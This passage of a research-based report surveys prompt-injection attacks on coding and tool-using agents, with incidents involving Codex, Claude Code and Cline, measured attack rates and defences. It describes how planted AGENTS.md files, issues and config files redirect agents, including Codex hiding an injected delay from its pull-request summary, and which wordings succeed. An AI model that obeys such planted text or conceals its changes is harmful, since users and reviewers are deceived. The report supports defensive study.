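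A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have run the same script. The main difference is that the agent went from the error to the fix without showing what the script would execute, which removed a point where the developer might have stopped to check.

Attackers can also plant text in the code itself. *Exploit Brief*, from the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, describes an attack on agents that check other people's software for security flaws. The researchers spread instructions through a library's source code and needed no instruction files or extensions. An agent can't avoid such text by ignoring the README, since its task is to read the code.

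### When a dependency writes the instruction file

Most projects use libraries written by other people, called dependencies. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how a malicious dependency could redirect Codex. NVIDIA's security testers wrote a small program that used a library they had made malicious, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting.

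During the build, the library checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the instructions in the file and added a five-minute delay to the program, which it left out of its description of the work. It also added a code comment with an instruction for AI summarisers not to mention the delay. The summary of the pull request (the proposed change that the team reviews) then didn't mention it either.

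NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk that a compromised dependency already poses, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment". The library was already running code where Codex was working, so it could probably have changed the program's files directly. An attacker who can already run code there can make sure the planted text enters the context, but has little need for an agent to obey it.

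The agent helps hide the change, which arrives in a pull request for work that someone asked for, with a description that matches the request. Anyone who compared the old and new code line by line could still see the delay. OpenAI raised this point, and NVIDIA replied that manual review has its limits. The extra risk therefore depends on how closely the team reads the agent's changes. NVIDIA also has an interest in the matter, since its advice includes using its own tools to test models and filter their inputs.

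### Issues and pull requests

OpenAI's argument depends on the attacker already being able to run code, so it doesn't apply where a stranger can reach the agent by opening an issue. Some projects automatically start an agent for each new issue, to sort it or suggest a fix, so whatever the stranger writes goes straight into the context.

The security company Novee presented attacks of this kind in August 2026. According to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026), the attacks targeted agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran in their own repositories with default settings. A single malicious issue could let an attacker steal passwords and access keys from Anthropic's and Google's workflows. In OpenAI's workflows, the attacker's instructions could persist in an AGENTS.md file and affect later stages of the work.

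All three companies made changes. Anthropic released several patches. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed what its tool trusts when no user is present. OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. OpenAI's changes are consistent with its reply to NVIDIA, because opening an issue takes far less access than compromising a library.

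An agent that blocks an attack through one route may still be vulnerable through another. In a demonstration by NVIDIA, the coding tool Cursor blocked a command planted in an issue but installed a malicious package from a pull request.

Novee's attacks were demonstrations, but an attacker appears to have used this route against Cline, another coding agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes how Cline's developers used an automated workflow that inserted issue titles into a model's prompt. The attacker opened and closed a series of test issues in January 2026. The researcher Adnan Khan emailed the developers about the flaw, but they ignored him. He published it on 9 February, and the developers fixed it about half an hour later.

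On 17 February, an attacker nevertheless used a compromised account to publish a malicious version of Cline on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. About eight hours passed before anyone withdrew support for it and issued a warning. The vulnerable workflow had been removed eight days earlier, so the attacker had probably obtained the necessary access before then. Closing that route into the agent's context would not have revoked any access the agent had already given away.

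### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security reported a planted AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. A coding agent working in that folder tried to follow the file's instruction to install a malicious npm package, but Forever's software stopped it, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Forever sells software that monitors agents, so it benefits from publicity about such attacks.

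The file targeted Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It was 13 kilobytes, or roughly 2,000 words, about as many as the longest real instruction file in the ETH Zurich study. Forever's researchers say the length and dull tone help because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever's researchers suspect it came from a website, because browsers can save a file to Downloads without asking the user. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of this with a harmless file. This confirms that a website could deliver such a file, but not that one did here.

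The file also has no effect unless someone starts an agent in that folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, which include Downloads once the user has worked there. Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser. These figures describe the opportunity for an attack, not how often anyone plants a file. Forever's customers, who buy agent-monitoring software, may also use agents more than most companies do.

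When Forever's researchers reproduced the attack, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless program in place of the real package. Before starting the user's task, Codex changed its computer-wide settings. Every later session, in any project, then ran the attacker's command, so the planted text had to enter the context only once.

The attack on Claude Code in the same reports was a demonstration by Forever's researchers. They wrote a different file, which told the agent to send its requests through a server they controlled. Claude Code complied about half the time, and the requests contained the user's login token, which let the researchers take over the account. Claude Code's rate was much lower, but the two rates aren't a fair comparison of the products because the files gave different instructions.

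According to Forever, OpenAI and Anthropic have no bug to fix, because an agent is supposed to follow the instruction file in its folder. That reasoning holds for a file the project's maintainers wrote, but the harness gives the same authority to a file of unknown origin. A record of where each file came from would at least let the harness treat the two differently.

In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) report that VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, has received steadily more skill files with risky or malicious instructions since the start of the year. One contained instructions for the agent to send passwords and access keys to an outside server without telling the user. It had been active for almost two months without being detected.

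Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra acknowledge that some of these files may have been harmless. Submissions also rise when more people use skills or check them, and a submitted file may never have reached a victim. Google sells the analysis that flagged these files. The evidence shows that people are writing malicious skills, but not how many ordinary sessions load one, which we would need to know to estimate the first factor in the chain.

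### TrustFall: no planted instruction needed

Attackers can also target a developer's computer through a repository without influencing the model. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published an attack called TrustFall, which uses a project's configuration files. These files can name an MCP server for the agent to use, which the harness has to start as a program on the developer's computer.

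Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes an attack that begins when a developer opens a malicious project in Claude Code. The harness displays a prompt to trust the folder, with "yes" already selected. If the developer presses Enter, the harness starts the attacker's program, which can read any file the developer can. This happens before the model has read anything or chosen any action, so even a model that never followed planted instructions would offer no protection.

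The three-factor chain therefore doesn't apply to TrustFall. The attack exploits trust in software, and better handling of the context wouldn't prevent it. Adversa AI also describes a milder version in which the project's settings approve certain tool calls in advance. The model still has to make the call, so the settings raise the third factor, the chance that the harness permits the action.

Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI also start such servers once the user trusts the folder. Gemini CLI's trust prompt lists the servers by name, Cursor's gives a general warning about them, and Copilot CLI's doesn't mention them. As of version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt doesn't mention them either, although an earlier version warned about them and let the user turn them off.

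Anthropic declined the report, arguing that a user who trusts a folder consents to everything in the project's configuration. Adversa AI accepts that boundary but argues the prompt doesn't tell users what they are agreeing to. Anthropic and Microsoft gave a similar reason for declining Forever Security's reports on the browsers built into their coding tools, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Forever's Gal Weizman replied that the tools are unusable without trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

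Anthropic's position makes sense for a developer who is about to run the project anyway, since running its tests would also execute its code. It is less convincing when the developer opens an unfamiliar project to have the agent check whether it is safe to run.

When Claude Code runs on a server that tests proposed changes, no trust prompt appears, so user consent can't justify running a program automatically. Adversa AI showed that a pull request containing a malicious configuration file could then start the attacker's program and steal the server's access keys without any action by the user.

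## When do agents obey injected instructions?

An agent can't defend against injection by ignoring every instruction in its tool results, because some of them help it complete the user's task. For example, an error message may name the command that installs a missing package. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and attackers write their instructions to look as if they do.

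### Did the agent resist the text or never read it?

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent does what the planted instruction asks. A low rate can mean that the agent resisted the instruction or that it never read it. The conditional attack success rate counts only the trials in which the agent read the text:

attack success rate = share of trials in which the agent reads the text × conditional attack success rate

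Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where You Inject Matters* that Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a project's main README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its runs, but often obeyed instructions planted there when it did. If it obeyed in 80% of the runs where it opened the files, it would still obey in fewer than 4% of all runs. A developer who saw only the overall rate might conclude that the model resists planted instructions, when it rarely opened the files containing them.

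An agent can also avoid attacks by doing less. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, planted instructions in the first tool result of 20 office tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of them, but in nine of the tasks it called no tool and so never saw the instructions. A useful test therefore also measures how many of the users' own tasks the agent completes.

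### One instruction in 36 places

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested whether agents obey the same injected instruction more often in some places than in others. They built three simulated environments: programming, everyday tools such as banking and travel booking, and team software such as Slack. These had 30 user tasks, 24 harmful requests and 36 places where an attacker's text could appear, including code files, restaurant reviews and calendar entries. The researchers kept the attack's wording fixed and changed only where it appeared. Programs checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful request.

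The table shows how often GPT-5.4 obeyed four of the seven programming requests once it had read them. The first two rows are for comparison, because text in those places normally comes from the user or the developer.

| Where the text was | List all files | Write an insecure database query | Copy the system's account file | Delete that file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| End of the user's prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
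| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 67% |
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Data files | 30% | 28% | 5% | 0% |
| Code files | 19% | 11% | 2% | 0% |

Averaged over all seven requests, GPT-5.4 obeyed the injected text 2.6 times as often in the README and TODO files as in code or data files. Almost all of the difference comes from the first two requests in the table. For the other five, it obeyed an average of about 2% of the time in documentation and 3% in code and data files. A README might plausibly contain a request to list files or add a function, but is unlikely to contain one to delete the computer's account file. So putting a request in documentation seems to help an attacker mainly when the request looks like ordinary project work.

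Guo and colleagues call this pattern the "trust region effect", though they acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, not anything like trust inside the model. Their prompts may have contributed to the effect by giving the README extra authority, since each programming task began by telling the agent to look through the project, including any setup notes and documentation.

Instructions in tool descriptions were almost as effective as instructions in the user's prompt. For an attacker who can write a tool description, it is a far better place for an injection than any file in the project. This fits the earlier finding that a tool description can redirect an agent even if the agent never calls the tool.

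The most effective places to inject instructions also differed between models. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick the best place for each attack on the everyday tools, its first choice worked in 42% of cases, compared with 53% for a fixed ranking based on earlier results. A defender who protects only the places that sound dangerous could likewise misjudge where attacks work best.

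### Most failed attacks leave no warning

Agents usually ignored the planted instructions that they read but didn't carry out. In the tests with everyday tools, GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of the injections that failed, attempted 18.0% without success and openly rejected 0.7%. GPT-5.4 openly rejected 33.2% and ignored the rest. Users therefore get no warning of most failed attacks, so a company can't estimate how often it is attacked by counting its agents' warnings.

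When an agent ignores an injected instruction without comment, it is also hard to tell why the attack failed. The agent may have identified the instruction as suspicious, as it does when it openly rejects one, or the wording may have had no effect, in which case different wording might work.

A model can evidently register that a passage is data and still follow instructions in it. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to tell from a model's internal calculations whether a passage was an instruction or data. This worked even when the content and format of the passage changed. The researchers then edited the calculations to see what would change the model's behaviour. In simulated attacks, edits at the planted text or just before the agent's next action reduced the attacks' success rate, while edits at random positions had little effect.

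### Eight models and one fixed text

Guo and colleagues also compared eight models using the same fixed text. These are conditional rates, averaged over all the places an outsider could write to.

| Model | Everyday tools | Programming | Team software |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
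| Grok 4.6 | 0.2% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | not tested | not tested |

Newer models aren't always more resistant. Grok 4.6 came out in August 2026 and obeyed injected instructions about as often as GPT-5.4 in programming. The harness may explain some of the differences between models, because the Claude models ran in Anthropic's harness for programming and team software, while the others ran in OpenAI's. But all eight models used the same harness for the everyday tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was still far more vulnerable there than every other model except GPT-4o.

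The low rates hold only for this text. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write injections and choose where to put them, rewarding it when GPT-4o obeyed. They then tested its attacks on GPT-5.4, which was not used in the training. GPT-5.4 obeyed in 10 of 30 cases, while three standard attack texts in the same places never worked. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. GPT-5.4 completed as many of the users' tasks as it did without an attack, so a user who checked only the finished work might not notice the attack. The paper reports no such test on GPT-5.6 or the Claude models.

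Wording also made a large difference in Rashidi's experiment. GPT-4o-mini obeyed a plainly worded instruction in 5 of 20 tasks and an instruction that assigned it a new role in 15 of 20. Rashidi concludes that the differences between wordings aren't statistically significant, but compared each wording only with one that claimed authority, which the model obeyed in 12 tasks. A direct comparison of the most and least successful wordings shows that chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

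### Injections near the end

Within a single document, a planted instruction tends to work best at the end. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o obeyed 39.5% of injections at the start of a text and 51.2% of those at the end. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.3% to 5.7% in team software but barely changed in programming, from 12.6% to 13.0%.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, found a much larger effect in some long documents. Published in August, their benchmark gives a model one document of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens and asks it to review a paper, screen a CV, review a code change or summarise an email thread. The planted text claims to come from someone in authority and asks for a particular outcome, such as approval of the code. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model:

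| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 100 documents, so chance could account for the differences in the email task but not for the rise in code review. The attack was least effective at the front and almost as effective in the middle as at the end. *Lost in the Middle* found a different pattern for facts, which models used best when they were at the start or end of the context. In paper review and CV screening, the attack worked so often that there was little room for position to make a difference.

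In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed an injection's position in the context without moving it within its document. They moved the tool descriptions from their usual place near the top of the context to after the newest tool result. In banking tasks, this shifted the end of the injection from 96% of the way through the context to 26%. The small model Qwen3-8B, running without a reasoning step, then obeyed the injection in 29% of cases, down from 48%. In Slack tasks, its rate fell from 68% to 54%.

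Both layouts contained the same material, so context length can't explain the drop. The unusual order may have made the model worse at using tools in general, and so less able to carry out an attack. Whatever the cause, experiments that put tool descriptions last probably understate the risk to ordinary agents.

### Does a longer context help the attacker?

Under the attention formula from earlier, adding neutral text to the context reduces the attention on the user's request and on the injection by the same proportion. If the injection gets twice as much attention as the request among 1,000 other tokens, it also gets twice as much among 100,000. If a longer context helps either the attacker or the user, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the instructions' positions, the content of the added text, or training on mostly short examples.

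Some results suggest that length hinders the attacker. In Rashidi's experiment, from May 2026, GPT-4o-mini obeyed 60% of injections in the first tool result, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. But the agent had often finished before it reached the later ones. Rashidi's counts also give the conditional rates:

| Tool call with the injection | Agent read it | Agent obeyed | Overall rate | Conditional rate |
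|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the drop after the first call occurs because the agent never read some of the text. The conditional rate also falls, but it is based on only 7 cases, 2 of them successes, which is too few to show that the agent had become harder to mislead. No task needed more than three tool calls, so the last two rows provide almost no evidence about long sessions.

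Guo and colleagues ran a better test of reading order. They took one task that required the agent to read four sources and rewrote the request to cover all 24 possible orders, in 1,440 runs. GPT-5.4's conditional rate was 6.8% when it read the injection first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it read the injection second, third and fourth. These differences could be due to chance. Only a few sources came before the injection, though, so the result may not hold after hundreds of tool calls.

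In another comparison, GPT-5.4 obeyed 23.8% of the injections it read during short programming tasks and 10.7% during long ones. The long tasks combined four or five jobs, so the user's request was also longer and more detailed. That request may have made the model more likely to follow the user, in which case the extra text around the injection doesn't fully explain the lower rate. The length of the file containing the injection had no clear effect.

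*LongPIBench* includes a contrary result. Liu and colleagues planted the same instruction in three versions of a paper: the abstract alone, the abstract plus two sections, and the full text. An undefended model obeyed in 92%, 93% and 98% of cases, which left little room for an increase. A model trained to resist injections obeyed in 0%, 2% and 78%. The 78% matches the average over all four of the benchmark's tasks, and the separate result for full papers is 100%, but with either figure the model obeyed far more often in the full text. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell whether dilution or position caused the increase.

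*MINE* (2026) isolates the effect of length more cleanly. It expands 694 short passages to about 4,000 words each while keeping the same question and answer, so researchers can compare the short and long versions of each case. This design still wouldn't show whether the extra text weakened the effect of the user's instruction or of the injection, because it could weaken both.

Researchers could separate those two effects by keeping the total length fixed and moving neutral text from before the injection to after it. This would bring the injection closer to the user's request and move it further from the model's reply. No study described here does exactly this. The closest is the layout experiment by Jia and colleagues, in which the attack worked less often when more text followed the injection. The tests of reading order varied the amount of text before the injection and found no clear effect.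 Together, these results are weak evidence that more text after an injection hinders the attacker, and they provide no good evidence that distance from the user's request helps the attacker.

An ordinary agent gives the attacker a favourable position anyway, because the newest tool result is at the end of the context when the model chooses its next action, however long the session has been. In the normal layout, 29% of the banking sessions in which Qwen3-8B obeyed the injection had it obeying in the same step that it read the injection, before later tool results could bury the text.

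The harness can also bring a buried instruction back into the context. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested instructions an attacker had planted in an agent's stored memory. The attack's success rate did not fall consistently after up to five harmless exchanges, because a later request could make the agent retrieve the planted instruction and add it to the context as a new passage.

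*AgentCanary* (2026) found that surrounding an injection with ordinary task material made it harder to notice but often weaker. A longer context may favour the attacker in attacks spread over many turns. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) cites an earlier study, GoalDrift, in which agents departed further from the user's intent as the attack went on. However, length alone may not explain this, because the amount of hostile text in such an attack grows with the context.

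### Measured rates for current models

The most useful recent comparison allows the attacker several attempts. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover programming, tool use and control of a graphical interface. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had become almost impossible to attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5:

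| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic helped build this test, and its own models rank first on it, but outside institutes were also involved, which makes the comparison more credible than a purely internal one.

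The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to the same system card, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If attacks could succeed in 2% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no success about 7% of the time.

Results for one model can vary enormously between tests. Opus 4.8 had a single-attempt rate of 0.5% on the shared benchmark, but VentureBeat reports 7.03% in programming against an attacker that adapted its attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In a browser, the figure before safeguards was about 31%. The range for GPT-5.6 is wider still:

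| Test of GPT-5.6 | What the attacker could do | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Guo and colleagues | Use one fixed text to request a harmful action | 0% to 0.6% |
| OpenAI's own tests (Sol) | Plant instructions in emails, web pages, files or tool results | 3.77% |
| Shared benchmark (Sol) | Make up to 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| *LongPIBench* | Claim authority to influence a judgement about a document | 61% |

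The OpenAI figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which notes that the figure doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in real use. In OpenAI's tests, Sol was slightly more vulnerable than Terra and Luna, the other versions of GPT-5.6, but on the shared benchmark it was the most resistant of the three. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so none of these figures describes its newest model.

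The 61% is so high partly because the attacker in *LongPIBench* asks for a favourable answer to the user's question, rather than for an action such as sending money or deleting a file. GPT-5.6 gave that answer in 8% of cases even without an attack. For GPT models, the benchmark also puts the document in a user message, which gives the planted text more authority than it would have in a tool result. But the attack also worked in a trial that supplied the document as a tool result, so the type of message can't be the whole explanation. The figure is more relevant to a company that uses agents to screen CVs than to one whose agents only write code.

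### When 1% is a high rate

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a success rate of 1% against an attacker that combined several known techniques, and describes this as a meaningful risk. Repetition is the reason. If an agent obeys each planted instruction with probability p, and its exposures are independent, the chance that it obeys at least one of n is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

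If an agent has a 1% chance of obeying an injected instruction at each exposure, its chance of obeying at least once in 100 exposures is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, the chance is 18%.

A team of 25 people who each run four sessions a day could accumulate about 100 exposures in a working week. This assumes the rates in the earlier example, where an agent read 200 documents per session and one document in 1,000 contained planted text. At those rates, an exposure occurs once every five sessions on average, so 100 exposures would take about 500 sessions. The rate of planted text is invented, and it is probably far lower in most collections.

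Comparing the formula's predictions below with published results for repeated attempts shows how far off the formula is. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and cover the model controlling a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
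|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If most successful attempts occur in the same few scenarios, more attempts there add little, and attempts elsewhere keep failing. In the programming tests of Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed.

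Jia and colleagues replayed sessions up to the moment the agent read the injection, then let it continue several times from the same point. When run without reasoning, Qwen3-8B nearly always repeated its first decision. In banking tasks, it obeyed in 97% of the reruns if it had obeyed originally, and in 6% if it hadn't. Reading the same text again in the same situation therefore added little risk.

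Turning on reasoning lowered the attacks' average success rate against the model from 42% to 32%. But the share of situations in which the model obeyed in some reruns and not in others rose from 7% to 28%, so an attacker had more to gain from repeating the same attack. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average success rate rose with reasoning, from 62% to 80%.

Dependence between exposures changes how the harm is distributed but not its average amount. Suppose one planted text in 100 always works on a certain model and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is again 1%. An agent that reads one of these texts, picked at random, 100 times has a 1% chance of obeying it every time and a 99% chance of never obeying it. Similarly, if a company's agents all use the same model and read the same web page, either all of them obey or none do. If the agents instead read 100 texts chosen at random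 from a large collection of this kind, the chance of at least one success is again 63%.

Real attackers can test many versions of an injection on their own copy of an agent and publish only the one that works, so their success rate per exposure is higher than the benchmark average. One successful injection can also affect every later session, as in the attack on Codex through the Downloads folder.

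## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defence can block attacks but also stop the agent from completing users' tasks. Dhouib and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2, a program that scans text for injections, on the AgentDojo benchmark with Gemma, a small Google model. The program cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%.

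Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* against directly comparing results from different studies, because the studies use different tasks and assume different attackers. The percentages below therefore compare each defence only with the alternatives in the same study.

### Training the model to resist

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced training models to rank instructions by their source. Later methods, such as SecAlign++, show the model pairs of replies to a context with a planted instruction, and train it to prefer the reply that does the user's task over the one that obeys the attacker.

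This training can also make a model ignore instructions it should follow. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user asks an agent to change a password and to finish without further help. The agent can retrieve the verification code with its own tools. The original model does so and changes the password, but the model with defensive training stops and asks the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues treat this as a failure in its own right. They suggest that the training often penalises following text in tool results and rarely rewards it, so the model learns to avoid acting on any guidance there.

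Their method, RAISED, works as follows:

1. The original model invents a small task with working tools. To finish it, an agent has to follow guidance in a tool result, such as a recovery step after an error.
2. The model solves the task, and a program checks the solution.
3. In a separate call, the model writes a planted instruction for one of the tool results, without seeing the user's request.
4. A copy of the model learns to respond to the text with the planted instruction as the original responded to the text without it.

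The last step compares the two models' probabilities for each next token v:

difference = Σ q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v))

Here q is the original model's probability on the clean text and p is the copy's probability on the text with the injection. Suppose the original gives 90% to a token that continues the user's task and 10% to another. The difference is 0.37 if the injection shifts the copy to 50% each, and zero if the copy stays at 90% and 10%. Training reduces this difference. The training data also includes clean texts, so that the copy keeps the original's ordinary behaviour.

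| Gemma | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks done without an attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks done without an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

Both methods stopped nearly all the attacks, but SecAlign++ reduced task completion far more than RAISED did, especially on AgentDyn. In that benchmark, the agent has to follow legitimate instructions in outside text, which RAISED trains models to do. RAISED also lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9% for a more resistant model, Qwen3.8-27B.

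RAISED adds no calls or tokens after training, but only someone with access to a model's weights can apply it. The tests used fixed attacks, written without reference to the defended model, so they don't show how well RAISED would resist an attacker who adapts. The planted instructions used in training came from a model that wasn't given the user's request, so RAISED may have taught the defended model to ignore text that looks out of place. An instruction written to fit a particular task could be harder for it to resist.

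### Filtering out irrelevant text

A filter removes suspicious or irrelevant text before the model reads it. The filter in *MINE* keeps the passages that best match the user's question and one another, instead of looking for attacks. This relies on the assumption that a planted instruction will be about something else.

The filter splits the retrieved text into passages of one or more sentences and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for the set of passages with the highest score:

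score = −½ × ln(1 − s²) − 0.4 × spread

Here s is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen passages, and the spread measures how far the passages lie from that average. A similarity of 0.8 contributes 0.51 to the score, while a similarity of 0.3 contributes 0.05. Attacks on a small Llama model succeeded 12.0% of the time when the filter did not penalise spread, compared with 0.5% when it did.

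The study's 694 matched pairs of short and long texts show how length affects different defences. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over five fixed kinds of attack:

| Defence | Attacks succeed: short | Attacks succeed: long | Right answers: short | Right answers: long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70% | 76% | 39% | 30% |
| RAGDefender (drops passages that cluster suspiciously) | 52% | 81% | 37% | 23% |
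| Repeat the user's request after the text | 29% | 25% | 68% | 70% |
| MELON (reruns the model without the request) | 14% | 11% | 30% | 23% |
| Detector trained on known attacks | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% |
| MINE | 0.6% | 0.4% | 92% | 89% |

The effect of text length depended on the defence. RAGDefender, which compares passages with one another but not with the question, became much less effective on long texts. A warning before the text not to follow instructions in it also became much less effective, with attacks succeeding 43% of the time on short texts and 81% on long ones. Repeating the request after the text worked about equally well at both lengths, perhaps because the request is then always near the model's reply.

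The trained detector blocked every attack in both the short and long texts, but it sometimes removed the answer too. When the planted text changed the subject gradually, as in a conversation, the model answered only 4% of questions correctly with the short texts and 20% with the long ones.

MINE does well here partly because most of the planted text is off-topic, like a request to write a shoe advertisement in a passage about architecture. The study also tested an attacker who knew the algorithm and its settings and planted two passages on the question's subject, at opposite ends of the text. The attack succeeded in 4.8% of short texts and 23.2% of long ones, and accuracy on the long texts fell to 65%. MINE kept 40 passages from each long text and only five from each short one, which may have left more room for planted passages in the long texts. A test with only fixed attacks would have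 missed this effect of length.

MINE needs no extra model calls, and it shortened the average response time on long texts because the model had less to read. It barely changed accuracy on short texts without an attack (92.2% with the filter and 92.5% without). But it splits text at the ends of sentences, so it may fail to separate a planted instruction from the useful content in code or structured tool results, both of which coding agents read a lot.

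### Cleaning the context and carrying on

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that lets the planted text enter the context, then checks whether it caused the agent's next action. After a tool returns a result, the harness saves the session and asks the model for its next action without carrying it out. It repeats this with two changes, made separately and together. One replaces the user's request with a probe that asks the model to quote anything in the tool result meant to control the agent. The other removes the quoted text.

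In one test, a user wanted to schedule a lunch. The description of a calendar event contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to the attacker and delete the sent message. The first two actions the model proposed were to look up a contact and create the lunch event. It still proposed both after the harness removed the planted text, so the harness left them alone. The third was to read the unread email:

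| | Original tool result | Planted text removed |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The model proposes reading the email | It no longer proposes this |
| Probe | The model reports the planted instruction | It no longer finds one |

The proposal disappeared even though the user's request stayed the same, so it must have depended on the planted text. The harness blocked the proposal and let the agent continue from the cleaned context, and the agent finished arranging the lunch.

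On 560 office tasks under attack, the agent completed 92% with AgentSentry, which lets the task continue after an alarm. When the harness ended the task at each alarm instead, it still stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 55%.

With AgentSentry, none of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against any of the three models tested, the newest of which was Qwen3-Max. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the true rate could still be up to 0.39% for attacks like these. When there was no attack, AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of tasks, and Qwen3-Max completed 80.4% of all tasks, compared with 85.6% without the defence. The larger drawback is the extra computation, as a task with no attack took an average of 38 seconds instead of 17 and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

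AgentSentry did worse when the attack developed over many steps. Zhang and colleagues built 96 longer tasks in which the harmful instruction took effect late, sat in the agent's stored memory or came in pieces from several sources. Eleven of the 96 attacks succeeded (11.5%), and protection weakened as the attacks got longer.

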